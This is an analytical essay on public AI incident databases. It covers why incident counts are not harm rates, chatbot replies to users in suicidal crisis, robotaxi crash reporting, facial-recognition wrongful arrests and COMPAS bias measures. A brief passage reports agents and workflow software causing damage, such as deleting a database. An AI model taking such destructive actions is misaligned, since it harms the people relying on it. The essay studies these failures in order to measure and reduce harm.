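Gao and colleagues studied whether developers worry about the failures that reach the public. They interviewed 16 people who build software on pre-trained models, which someone else has trained and shared, and identified eight concerns. Another 86 practitioners rated the importance of each concern from 1 to 5. Two coders then applied the same eight labels to the 874 incidents. After two practice rounds of 50 incidents, their agreement reached a kappa of 0.71, and they settled later disagreements by discussion.

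| Concern | Average rating | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Content of fine-tuning data (used to adapt a model) | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Data leaks and privacy breaches | 4.55 | 2.1% |
| Content of pre-training data | 4.52 | 0.5% |
| Storage and handling of data | 4.35 | 3.1% |
| Malicious use | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Reliability and robustness | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 4.24 | 32.4% |
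| Irresponsible or unintended use | 4.21 | 30.9% |

The three concerns with the lowest ratings are the three most common in the incidents. This contrast is easy to overstate because all the ratings fall within 0.35 of a point. Journalists can also see a system's output but rarely its training data, so if bad data makes a hiring tool biased, they report only the bias.

The systems in the incidents also differ from those in the projects that survey respondents described. Computer vision featured in 43% of the incidents but only 15% of the projects, and safety-critical systems made up 20% of the incidents and 9% of the projects. Developers have little reason to worry about failures that their own systems can't have, as when someone builds customer-service software and the failure is a car running a red light.

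Gao and colleagues conclude more narrowly that developers pay too little attention to how people misuse their software. This seems right, particularly for irresponsible use, which includes relying too heavily on a system's output. Only six of the 16 interviewees raised it. But 13 of the 16 raised harmful output, which still accounts for almost a third of the incidents, so more awareness alone is unlikely to fix that problem.

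### How generative AI changes the picture

Li and colleagues sorted their 499 incidents into 14 failure modes and grouped these by stage. They traced 301 incidents to use of the system, 118 to development and evaluation, 112 to design and nine to release. An incident could appear in more than one group. For instance, when a lawyer filed citations that a chatbot had invented, the coders recorded both a hallucination and improper use, since the lawyer could have checked them.

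Hallucination was common among the 219 incidents involving text, but malicious use was the leading failure mode for images, audio and video. Most of the people harmed, such as the subjects of deepfakes, had never used the system. When users were harmed, hallucination was the most common cause. A benchmark of factual accuracy therefore protects users more than anyone else. To protect other people, a developer also has to test what a hostile user could do with the product.

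Li and colleagues contrast these results with an earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, in which most of the harm was unintentional and fell on the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI. That is plausible, but the earlier researchers also used a language model to code the incidents. The MIT tracker is a better check because it applies the same scheme to every year. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the proportion of incidents caused deliberately rose every year from 2021 to 2025, which supports Li and colleagues' explanation.

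### Why the rankings differ

How a failure is counted depends heavily on the labelling rules. Li's team counted invented legal citations under two failure modes. Gao's scheme would probably count them as both unreliability and irresponsible use, and CSET's as an AI failure and perhaps a failure of human oversight. The MIT tracker's model has to assign a single domain, most likely misinformation, so the totals would not include the lawyer's carelessness.

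This rule probably explains why human-computer interaction, which includes overreliance, has under 3% of the tracker's incidents, while Gao's coders found irresponsible or unintended use in 31%. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) suggests scoring each incident's relevance to every domain instead.

Giving each incident a single label also means choosing which failure to record. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) labels each of its 1,331 incidents involving children by the failure closest to the harm. Under that rule, the label will often be a bad actor or a careless user rather than an earlier design fault, even though the design fault may be easier to test for.

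The results also depend on when the incidents were counted. An earlier run of the MIT labels, on the AI Incident Database site, covers 988 incidents. It probably dates from the first half of 2025, since the database held 874 incidents that January and more than 1,200 by October. The malicious actors category made up 28.6% of that run, less than a percentage point above Gao's figure for malicious use. By June 2026 it made up 37.9%. Most of the gap between Gao's figure and the current tracker's therefore seems to come from newer incidents.

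The same early run put system failures at 26.4%, about half of Gao's figure for unreliability. Labels explain this gap better than dates do, because MIT's scheme has separate domains for false information and discrimination, and an incident placed in either cannot also count as a system failure.

Another problem is that one record may stand for a single forged video or for a large number of them. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) cites an estimate that the chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour around the start of 2026, and no database would have a record for each image.

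The ranking is different again in engineers' own records. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) covers 150 failures with documented root causes in systems built from several AI components. Of these, 97 came from public post-mortems and issue trackers for 12 open-source projects, and 53 from companies' anonymised reports. Document retrieval caused 38 of the failures, text generation 31, tools 29, coordination between components 28 and integration 24. Newspapers would not cover many of these failures, such as a program that retries the same step forever. A team releasing a similar system would learn more about its likely technical faults from this list than from the AIID.

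Deliberate harm and unintended harm from systems that go wrong are both common in all four counts of public incidents. Deliberate harm ranges from at least 24% of CSET's sample to about 40% of Li's, while unintended harm accounts for roughly a fifth to a half of incidents. Which is more common depends on the method and the date. The four counts are not independent, because they all draw on the AIID.

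### From cars and classifiers to deepfakes and agents

According to Booth, autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were the systems that appeared most often in the AIID before 2023. Since then, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered all three combined. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now attributes about half of all reported incidents to systems that generate images, voices or video.

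The two runs of the MIT labels show where the growth came from.

| Risk domain | Earlier run (988 incidents) | June 2026 (1,498 incidents) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 283 | 567 | 284 |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 261 | 314 | 53 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 219 | 243 | 24 |
| Misinformation | 109 | 196 | 87 |
| Privacy and security | 76 | 112 | 36 |
| Both other domains | 40 | 66 | 26 |

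Malicious actors account for 56% of the increase. The model may have relabelled some older incidents between the two runs, so the differences are approximate. They are consistent with an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which attributed 35% of all incidents and 57% of those from 2025 to malicious actors. That version classified 329 of the 426 malicious incidents as fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. This category also includes humiliating or sexual images, so money was not always the motive.

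Older kinds of failure still occur. The share of incidents that MIT's model attributes to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, but the total number of incidents grew quickly. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford AI Index totals of 149 incidents in 2023 and 362 in 2025. A failure whose share halved over those two years would still account for about a fifth more incidents.

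Smaller trends are less reliable than the growth in fraud, which is far too large for a few wrong labels to explain. The MIT AI Risk Initiative once listed false or misleading information among the categories whose share had risen every year since 2022. Booth reports that misinformation incidents fell in 2025, and the rise no longer appears in the current notes. The initiative has compared its models' labels with those of human experts on only ten incidents, so one changed label moves agreement on the domain by ten percentage points.

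Editors' choices also affect the mix of incidents. Atherton sorted the 109 records added between February and April 2026 by type of harm, and the largest category, with 22 records, was scams and consumer fraud using synthetic media. Nine of those came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, a region where Atherton had been searching for incidents the database had missed. Some dated from 2023 or 2024.

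The same batch contained seven incidents in which agents or other workflow software caused damage, which Atherton calls a pronounced cluster. None of the four counts has a label for agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* notes that the OECD's monitor, AIAAIC and the MIT tracker have no explicit field for how an agent failed. In the MIT tracker, an agent that deletes a database would probably go under "lack of capability or robustness", along with a car that misreads a sign. A tester looking for agent failures therefore has to search the text of the records.

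### Bias, miscalibration and poor traceability in the counts

Bias is the easiest of the three to find, but none of the four counts covers bias alone. CSET includes it under AI failure. Gao's team used one label for biased, violent, offensive and sexual output, and MIT's scheme puts bias and toxic content in the same domain.

Bias can be estimated to account for between 135 and 199 of the 988 incidents in the earlier MIT run, or roughly 14% to 20%. The model placed 219 incidents under discrimination and toxicity and labelled 115 of them as unfair discrimination or misrepresentation. The other 104 involved either toxic content or unequal performance across groups, which is also a form of bias. The AI Incident Database page doesn't give separate counts for these two subdomains because it lists only the five largest. The smallest of those five has 84 incidents, so each unlisted subdomain must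 have between 20 and 84. The June 2026 total for the domain is a poor guide to bias today because toxic content has taken a growing share of it since 2020, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative.

None of the four has a label for miscalibration. The closest label is Li's "hallucination", which covers false claims that a system presents as facts and applies to 56 incidents. Other cases are probably among Gao's 440 incidents of unreliability, or under misinformation and overreliance in MIT's scheme. Nobody can calculate a rate of miscalibration from these records, because press reports seldom include a system's stated confidence and a single incident cannot show how often the system is right when it sounds equally sure.

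The labels capture almost no cases of poor traceability. Li's team recorded three cases of "lack of transparency", but in these, developers failed to explain a model's abilities and limits. In the earlier MIT run, 253 of the 261 system failures were labelled as a lack of capability or robustness, which leaves at most eight for a lack of transparency or interpretability.

Incident records often do not identify the system or developer involved. Hoffmann could not determine the type of system in 48 of 200 incidents, and Booth reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer. Atherton told Booth that when a scam spreads on Facebook or Instagram, the coverage mentions Meta but not the tool used to make the fake. These gaps reflect what the public can trace. A company may have complete logs that it never published, or no logs at all, and readers of the databases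 cannot tell which.

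## Why incident counts are not failure rates

In June 2026 the MIT tracker held more than twice as many incidents involving malicious actors as incidents involving discrimination or toxic content. It would be a mistake to conclude that malicious use harms people more than twice as often, or that a new system is more than twice as likely to suffer from it. The number of incidents in a database depends on three quantities:

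recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × reporting chance

An incident count is the product of exposure, the harm rate and the reporting chance. Exposure is the number of occasions on which the harm could have occurred, such as miles driven or medical notes written. The harm rate is the number of harms divided by exposure, and the reporting chance is the probability that a harm ends up in the database. Testers usually want the harm rate, but they can't work it out from the count alone.

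Suppose that doctors use an AI scribe in 1 million consultations one year and 3 million the next. Between the two years, an update halves the scribe's rate of harmful errors, and growing interest from journalists doubles the chance that each error is reported. The number of reported incidents would then about triple, even though the error rate had halved.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations (exposure) | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
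| Harmful errors per million consultations (harm rate) | 100 | 50 |
| Harmful errors | 100 | 150 |
| Reporting chance | 10% | 20% |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 30 |

Suppose an AI scribe becomes half as likely to make a harmful error in each consultation, but it is used in three times as many consultations and each error is twice as likely to be reported. The incident count triples even though each consultation is half as risky. The total number of harmful errors also rises by half, so a health ministry could reasonably worry more than before, while a clinic choosing a scribe could worry less. A count can also fall while a system gets worse, if people stop using it or the press loses interest.

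### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to estimate the harm rate from public data. They borrow from epidemiology, where researchers also work from incomplete case reports in populations of uncertain size.

The analyst begins with a question that specifies a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event to count, and a timeframe. For the scribe, the question might be how many consultation notes (subject) that a doctor signs without editing (opportunity) contain an invented symptom (risk event) per year (timeframe). The analyst must therefore decide what counts as one harm before looking at any numbers.

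The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two periods. The evidence for each estimate falls into one of four tiers:

- Tier 1: an authoritative source, such as official crash filings, gives the figure directly.
- Tier 2: the analyst combines several partial sources.
- Tier 3: experts suggest a plausible range.
- Tier 4: the analyst declines to estimate, because the experts disagree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

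The result can be no more reliable than the weaker of the two estimates. Incident databases help only by setting a floor, since the true amount of harm cannot be lower than the amount on record.

Finally, the two trends place the question in one of four categories, which Mengesha and colleagues call trajectories.

| | Harm rate rising | Harm rate falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Escalating: investigate urgently | Mitigating: safeguards seem to work, so keep monitoring |
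| **Exposure falling** | Concentrating: protect those still exposed | Receding: further action may be unnecessary |

If the evidence cannot establish one of the trends, the question is "unclassifiable". The categories describe only direction, so a harm can be "Mitigating" while the number of people it affects is large and growing, as in the invented scribe example.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues test the method on US users who turn to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They compare how many of these conversations in 2024 and 2025 include a reply that encourages the user or fails to discourage them. The risk event is therefore a bad reply, whether or not anyone was hurt afterwards.

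Nobody publishes this number, so they built a Tier 2 estimate:

1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. Using the US share of those users and ChatGPT's share of web traffic, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that weekly US users of all chatbots grew from 34 million to 243 million.
2. OpenAI said in October 2025 that about 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share to every month gave the exposure.
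3. OpenAI also published how often its models gave undesired replies in difficult conversations of this kind. From this, Mengesha and colleagues put the share of bad replies at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm (exposure) | about 4 million | about 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | about 2.4 million | about 4 million |
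| Harm rate | 60% | 33% |
| Matching AIID incidents | 2 | 12 |
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 |
| AIM incidents after removing duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 |

The harm rate fell to about 56% of its earlier level while exposure tripled, so the trajectory is "Mitigating". The number of harmful conversations still rose by a factor of about 1.7.

The 0.15% figure and the US share of users do not affect the harm rate, because they appear in both harm and exposure and cancel out when harm is divided by exposure. The fall in the harm rate depends almost entirely on OpenAI's figures for its own models, so the assumptions about those figures most need checking.

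The calculation assumes that other chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT did. This assumption matters more for 2025 than for 2024, because OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years. By May 2026 Google had released no comparable data for Gemini. The calculation applies the 60% figure for bad replies to all of 2024, although OpenAI published nothing on models older than GPT-4o. That figure comes from difficult conversations, so it probably overstates how often chatbots replied badly in ordinary ones. The estimate also treats all users alike, but most of the prominent suicide cases involve teenagers, many of whom use companion apps designed to agree with them. We can't conclude much from it about whether those apps have become safer.

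Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. A simulation with these margins gave "Mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "Unclassifiable" 31.6% and "Escalating" 9.8%. An improvement is therefore about six times as likely as a deterioration, but the margins are rough guesses. The simulation also varies the four estimates independently, so it does not account for a mistake that affects several at once.

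Someone who looked only at the databases would have concluded the opposite, because matching incidents rose sixfold in the AIID and almost tenfold in AIM. Of the AIID's 12 matches in 2025, six concerned individual people, three were reports of safety tests, and three were general stories covering many users. Two of those general stories raised the software's estimate of harms in the records from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Individual cases in the AIID rose from two to six, the same tripling as in the scribe example, and again the estimated harm rate fell by almost half. Nearly all of the estimated 4 million conversations are absent from both databases, because the press seldom learns of a bad reply unless somebody is hurt.

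The method works poorly for deliberate harm. Attackers do not disclose how often they try, and most failed attempts go unreported, so exposure is very hard to estimate. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, and could classify voice-clone fraud only by using a weak measure of exposure. This gap is serious because much of the recent growth in incidents comes from malicious use.

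### Which harms get recorded

A harm has to pass six stages before it appears in a database. Somebody must notice it, recognise that AI was involved, make a record that survives, and give that record to someone who reports the harm. The report must then reach the database and meet its definition of an incident. If half the harms that reached each stage passed it, one in 64 would appear in the database.

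Some harms are more likely to be reported than others, so the percentages in an incident database are unreliable as well as the totals. If two failures are equally common but one is reported 10% of the time and the other 1%, the first will make up about 91% of the records.

**Press attention.** *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) points out that journalists prefer surprising or controversial events. A failure may therefore drop out of the news as it becomes routine. Medicine has a similar problem. Australia's medicines regulator, the TGA, warns that publicity about a possible side effect influences how many people report it. The number of articles on an incident doesn't measure its importance either. In the same paper, one prolific AIID contributor said they stopped looking for articles when new ones were no longer interesting or time ran out.

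Richards and colleagues found that the AIID's sources were almost exclusively in English. Agarwal and Nene reported that, in May 2024, 46.9% of AIAAIC's entries came from the United States and 5.9% from China, and that four named people had submitted about half of the AIID's incidents. With so few contributors, one person's curiosity can shift the counts. After reading about manipulated videos in Kosovo's election, Atherton searched back through the local press, and at least 15 of the 148 records added from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than 2 million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

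Such searches also change the totals for earlier years. A Maryland arrest from June 2021 entered the AIID only in mid-2026. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the AIID's figures for past years keep changing. The latest year's count is therefore likely to be too low at first, and an apparent fall may disappear as editors add missed incidents.

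Incident databases can miss diffuse harm. Mengesha and colleagues describe a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. Each person loses a little, nobody can afford to sue, no journalist investigates, and the lender replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern. A robotaxi that kills a pedestrian, by contrast, will almost certainly be recorded. A database could therefore hold many robotaxi crashes and no cases of unfair lending, even if unfair lending harmed far more people.

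Investigators can measure the chance that a harm gets reported by looking for harms independently of the reports. *US hospital incident reporting systems do not capture most adverse events* (Roehr, 2012) describes how US government inspectors did this with a random sample of 780 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme. Hospitals had captured only 14% of the adverse events, mostly because staff were unsure what to report. A chatbot developer could do the same by reviewing a random sample of conversations and checking how many of the harmful ones had led to a complaint.

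### Fear of liability

McGregor blames companies' reluctance to record incidents on fear of product liability, and points to a March 2026 verdict in which a US jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction. Roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits were waiting on the result.

McGregor does not measure how many reports this fear prevents, but aviation offers some evidence that such fears deter reporting. In the 1970s, after a fatal TWA crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report close calls. It received no reports, according to General Aviation News (2012), because the FAA could also take away a pilot's licence. In 1976, a new scheme began under NASA, which keeps the identities of people who report from the FAA. The FAA also grants them limited immunity from enforcement. AI companies would be harder to reassure, because a regulator's promise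 not to punish a company does not stop an injured customer from suing.

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. Many companies already have much of this material in user complaints and bug reports. They also know how much people use their products, so their testers can calculate harm rates that outsiders cannot.

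Companies say little in public even after an incident becomes known. Richards and colleagues examined 163 reports that AIID editors had tagged as responses, a label meant for official statements by developers and deployers. They found that 97% did not qualify. Many recorded the reactions of victims or legislators, or quoted a company's answer to a journalist.

Company filings contain just as little information about incidents. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 307 of the 1,389 AIID incidents dated 2019 to 2026 with 21 US-listed companies. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after each incident.

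| What the filings contained | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The specific incident | 4 (1.3%) |
| Only a lawsuit or investigation that followed from it | 3 (1.0%) |
| Only general language about that technology or type of harm | 278 (90.6%) |
| Nothing related | 22 (7.2%) |

Seven disclosures is an upper limit, because a second coder disagreed about all three incidents in the second row. Only 84 of the 278 incidents had a filing whose general language covered both the technology and the type of harm. The seven disclosures mostly involved large losses or legal proceedings. Zillow reported costs of about $304 million from closing its algorithm-driven home-buying business, and General Motors reported $478 million from restructuring its robotaxi company, Cruise. None of the 57 incidents involving generative AI errors appeared in the filings.

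These results show that filings are no substitute for an incident database, but they do not prove that companies hide incidents or that fear of liability explains their silence. A chatbot's false answer rarely affects the finances of a company the size of Alphabet, so it may not be material to investors. The study also started with incidents already public, so it cannot show how many others companies know about.

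### When reporting is compulsory

Mandatory reporting should make incidents more likely to be reported and make that likelihood more even across incidents. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required named companies to report certain crashes in which automated driving or driver assistance was on within the 30 seconds before the crash. These records are much more systematic than press reports, but they still give the number of reported crashes, not a failure rate.

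NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies do not have to disclose how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so a company with more crashes may simply have driven more miles. Cars also differ in what they can record and transmit, so a manufacturer whose cars automatically transmit data on every crash may appear worse than one that relies on customers to call. In June 2025, NHTSA introduced a property-damage threshold for minor crashes involving fully automated vehicles, so counts from before and after that date are not directly comparable.

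The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body, had to exclude about five in six of these records to calculate a crash rate. In a letter to the regulator, IIHS (2026) said it had first excluded 25% of the records because the event happened off public roads, a person was driving, or there had been no crash. It then excluded 78% of the rest because they were milder than anything a human driver would normally report to the police.

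*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared the remaining crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers. Waymo's robotaxis had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities and periods, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. The comparison depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes a human would have reported, but the gap is large enough that a fair amount of error would not close it. The comparison was possible only because Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. No other major robotaxi operator does so, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), and IIHS wants the regulator to make mileage reports compulsory.

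Aviation's voluntary reporting system is 50 years old, but the FAA, which sponsors it, still does not treat its reports as a measure of how often incidents occur. The agency says the reports "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends", because too many things influence whether someone files one. It considers them very effective for identifying hazards and the early signs of accidents.

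### What counts can support

A single well-documented AI incident shows that a failure can happen in real use, which is often reason enough to test for it. The absence of recorded incidents shows much less, since the failure might be rare, hard to notice or of no interest to journalists.

A count also gives a minimum amount of harm, provided that someone has removed the duplicates and checked the allegations. Mengesha and colleagues think AI harm is so underreported that even a database with some duplicates probably gives a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm.

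We can sometimes infer something about the harm rate from a count if other evidence puts limits on exposure and the reporting chance. Suppose that records of a failure rise twelvefold in a year, sales figures show that use tripled, and the reporting chance cannot have more than doubled. The harm rate must then have at least doubled, because 12 / (3 × 2) = 2. The calculation needs clean data and reasonably large numbers. AIM's self-harm entries rose from 8 to 77, but after cleaning, the rise was from one incident to three, which could easily be chance.

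Reports that continue after a repair show that the repair was incomplete. Waymo finished installing new software in November 2025 to stop its robotaxis from passing stopped school buses. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles, and said that most of the reported incidents had occurred after the installation (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*). The software may still have made these failures less frequent, because more driving or closer scrutiny since then could have increased the number of reports.

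Several similar incidents can also point to a shared defect. In May 2026 NHTSA began investigating the robotaxi developer Avride after identifying 16 crashes. Its cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for traffic, and hit objects that partly blocked the lane. Avride replied that its incidents were falling relative to its mileage. In August it recalled 223 vehicles because their software could change lanes without giving way, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. Investigators did not need a crash rate to find the defect, even though Avride may well have been right about the trend.

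## Bias and unequal error rates

Even 20 wrongful arrests can't establish that a system is biased, because bias is a difference in error rates between groups and incident records don't contain rates. Testers have to measure each group's error rates separately. They also have to decide beforehand which rate to compare, since the same system can be biased by one reasonable measure and unbiased by another.

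### What bias is and how to measure it

Suppose a bank's fraud detector wrongly freezes the accounts of 5% of honest customers. If the rate is the same in every group, the detector is inaccurate but not biased. But if one in six honest customers is an immigrant, the overall rate could also be 5% because the detector freezes the accounts of 15% of honest immigrants and 3% of other honest customers. The detector would then be biased, and testers couldn't detect this from the overall rate alone.

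Groups can also differ in their base rate, which is how common the predicted outcome really is. A cancer test that flags more 70-year-olds than 30-year-olds is not biased for that reason, because more 70-year-olds have cancer. But measured base rates can be misleading. Arrest records, for example, depend on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes.

Offensive output is a different problem from unequal error rates. A chatbot that writes a racist insult does harm, but it may answer questions equally well for everyone. A filter that blocks insults doesn't help qualified women whom a hiring tool rejects.

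For a system that flags people, testers mostly use three measures and calculate each one separately by group.

| Measure | Calculation | What it tells a tester |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (FPR) | Wrong flags ÷ everyone who should not be flagged | How often an innocent person gets flagged |
| False negative rate (FNR) | Missed cases ÷ everyone who should be flagged | How often the system misses a real case |
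| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Correct flags ÷ all flags | How often a flag is right |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real cases that the system catches, or 1 − FNR.

### Wrongful arrests after face matches

Police in the United States have wrongly arrested at least 16 people after false facial recognition matches. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a rights group that represents some of them, knew of 15 in June 2026, according to its *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition Match* (2026). It listed ten states where this had happened, not including Kentucky. The sixteenth case is from Kentucky, where a federal judge in November let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue a detective over a 2024 arrest for cheque fraud, ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. Prosecutors had dropped the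 charges after Osorio showed that he was not at the bank.

Other counts of these wrongful arrests are lower. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine documented cases as of March 2026. CSET found at least eleven incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) in 2025, but one incident can involve several people, and the AIID's *Incident 896* covers at least eight. The ACLU's figure is easier to check because its lawyers Yu and Wessler published 14 names, with places and dates, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance on facial recognition technology*.

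The true number is probably well above 16. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, but Yu and Wessler did not add her to the list until almost five years later. They say that the police did not tell the court about the face match when they applied for a warrant. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* describes an allegation that the city's officers made thousands of unlawful arrests based on matches. That figure is not comparable with the 16, because an arrest can be unlawful even when the software found the right person.

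Most of the known victims are Black, although Williams and Robert Dillon, the man in the ACLU's June case, are white. This could be because the software confuses Black faces more often, because police databases hold a disproportionate number of Black people's photographs, or because police run more searches for Black suspects. The arrests alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

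### What laboratory tests show

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains how it measures false matches. Each algorithm scores the similarity of high-quality portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, and a score above a threshold counts as a false match. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that its overall false match rate is 3 in 100,000, then compares the rate across groups.

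In the June talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) showed false match rates for one algorithm from the company Innovatrics, measured on pairs of men aged 20 to 35 born in the same country.

| Country of birth | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 |
| Kenya | 1 in 2,700 |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |

A face recognition algorithm mistook one young man from Ghana for another about 15 times as often as it mistook one young man from Poland for another. The portraits were good, so poor photography doesn't explain the gap. NIST suggests that one cause is that the training data includes too few faces from some groups.

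Most of the face recognition algorithms that NIST has tested showed some bias, but the top-ranked ones have very small differences between groups in the latest benchmarks, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. Because bias varies between algorithms, a buyer needs the figures for the particular algorithm and version on offer.

Small differences in the error rates for single pairs grow when police search a whole database. Suppose they search 1,000 photographs of men who share the suspect's origin and age group, and the suspect is not among them. At the rates above, the chance of at least one false match is about 4% if the men are all from Poland and 48% if they are all from Ghana. These estimates are rough because systems built for large databases may use stricter thresholds. NIST also warns that some search algorithms don't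 compare photographs one pair at a time, so testers have to measure those algorithms directly.

### From a weak match to an arrest

Grother argues that current face search will find the right person if the algorithm is recent, the picture is decent and not too old, and that person is in the database. For wrongful arrests, the last condition matters most. In an investigation, police often set no similarity threshold, so the software returns the most similar faces for somebody to review. If the offender isn't in the database, every face on that list belongs to an innocent person, and the best algorithms will be very good at finding lookalikes.

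Similarity scores are less helpful than they seem, because a score is not the probability that the match is right and each developer uses its own scale. WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026) reports that a database had flagged Dillon as a "93% match" for a man who tried to lure a child at a restaurant 300 miles from Dillon's home. Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm scored them 0.41, a strong match on its scale, while a 2014 algorithm scored them 0.56, a failed match on its scale.

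Poor images make both false negatives and false positives more likely. NIST notes that underexposed photographs of dark-skinned people raise false negatives. Grother shows that very low resolution and turned heads can also raise false positives, because they make strangers' faces harder to tell apart. The search that led to Dillon used grainy surveillance photographs. NIST's figures by group come from clean portraits, so they don't establish how large the gaps between groups are with grainy photographs.

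For a false match to lead to a wrongful arrest, police must also treat the lookalike as the culprit. In at least seven of the cases that Yu and Wessler list, officers put the software's candidate in a photo line-up beside people who looked less like the suspect, and a witness picked the candidate. The witness was repeating the software's comparison, though the choice looked like independent confirmation. In other cases, officers only compared the two photographs themselves.

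Police also missed or ignored evidence that should have stopped the arrests. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. In Dillon's case, according to the ACLU, police did not tell the court that a restaurant employee had described the suspect as a regular, or that a search of number-plate readers had found no trace of Dillon's car nearby.

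Kimberlee Williams's case shows how the warning attached to a face recognition match can get lost as the match is passed along. A bank investigator emailed a picture of a fraudster to a list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list ran it through face recognition and replied with her name. The investigator told one county's police that software had identified her. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her. Williams, who had been at home in Oklahoma during the frauds, spent six months in jail.

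Written policies have not been enough to prevent wrongful arrests based on face matches. According to Osorio's complaint, the detective's department allowed matches to be used only as leads. A rule that restricts warrant requests looks more promising. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a face match and a photo line-up, and Indiana has a similar law. Detroit's facial recognition searches have fallen 91% since 2023, according to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). Far fewer people are now at risk, so an absence of new wrongful arrests there would be weak evidence that the rule works.

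An ordinary accuracy test would probably have missed most of these cases, since it measures how often an algorithm finds people who are in the database. A more useful test would search with grainy pictures of people who are not in it and record how similar the top candidate looks for each demographic group. A police department could then slip some of those candidates into realistic case files and count how many its officers would seek a warrant for.

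### COMPAS and the choice of measure

COMPAS is a risk score that US courts have used in bail and sentencing decisions to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether those defendants faced a new charge within two years, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. Their results are probably the best-known example of algorithmic bias.

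| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Did not reoffend, but scored medium or high (FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended, but scored low (FNR) | 28% | 48% |
| Medium or high scores that proved right (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica focused on COMPAS's false positive rate, which was almost twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the scores predicted reoffending equally well for both groups, because Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. The figures for predictive value broadly support Northpointe, and ProPublica was also right about the false positive rates.

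The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed later that year that this was not a coincidence. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. The system correctly flags *N* × *p* × TPR of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the *N* × (1 − *p*) people who should not be flagged gives

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR

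If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and the same true positive rate (TPR) but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. For example, if each group has 1,000 people and a PPV and TPR of 0.6, the group with the higher base rate will have the higher false positive rate.

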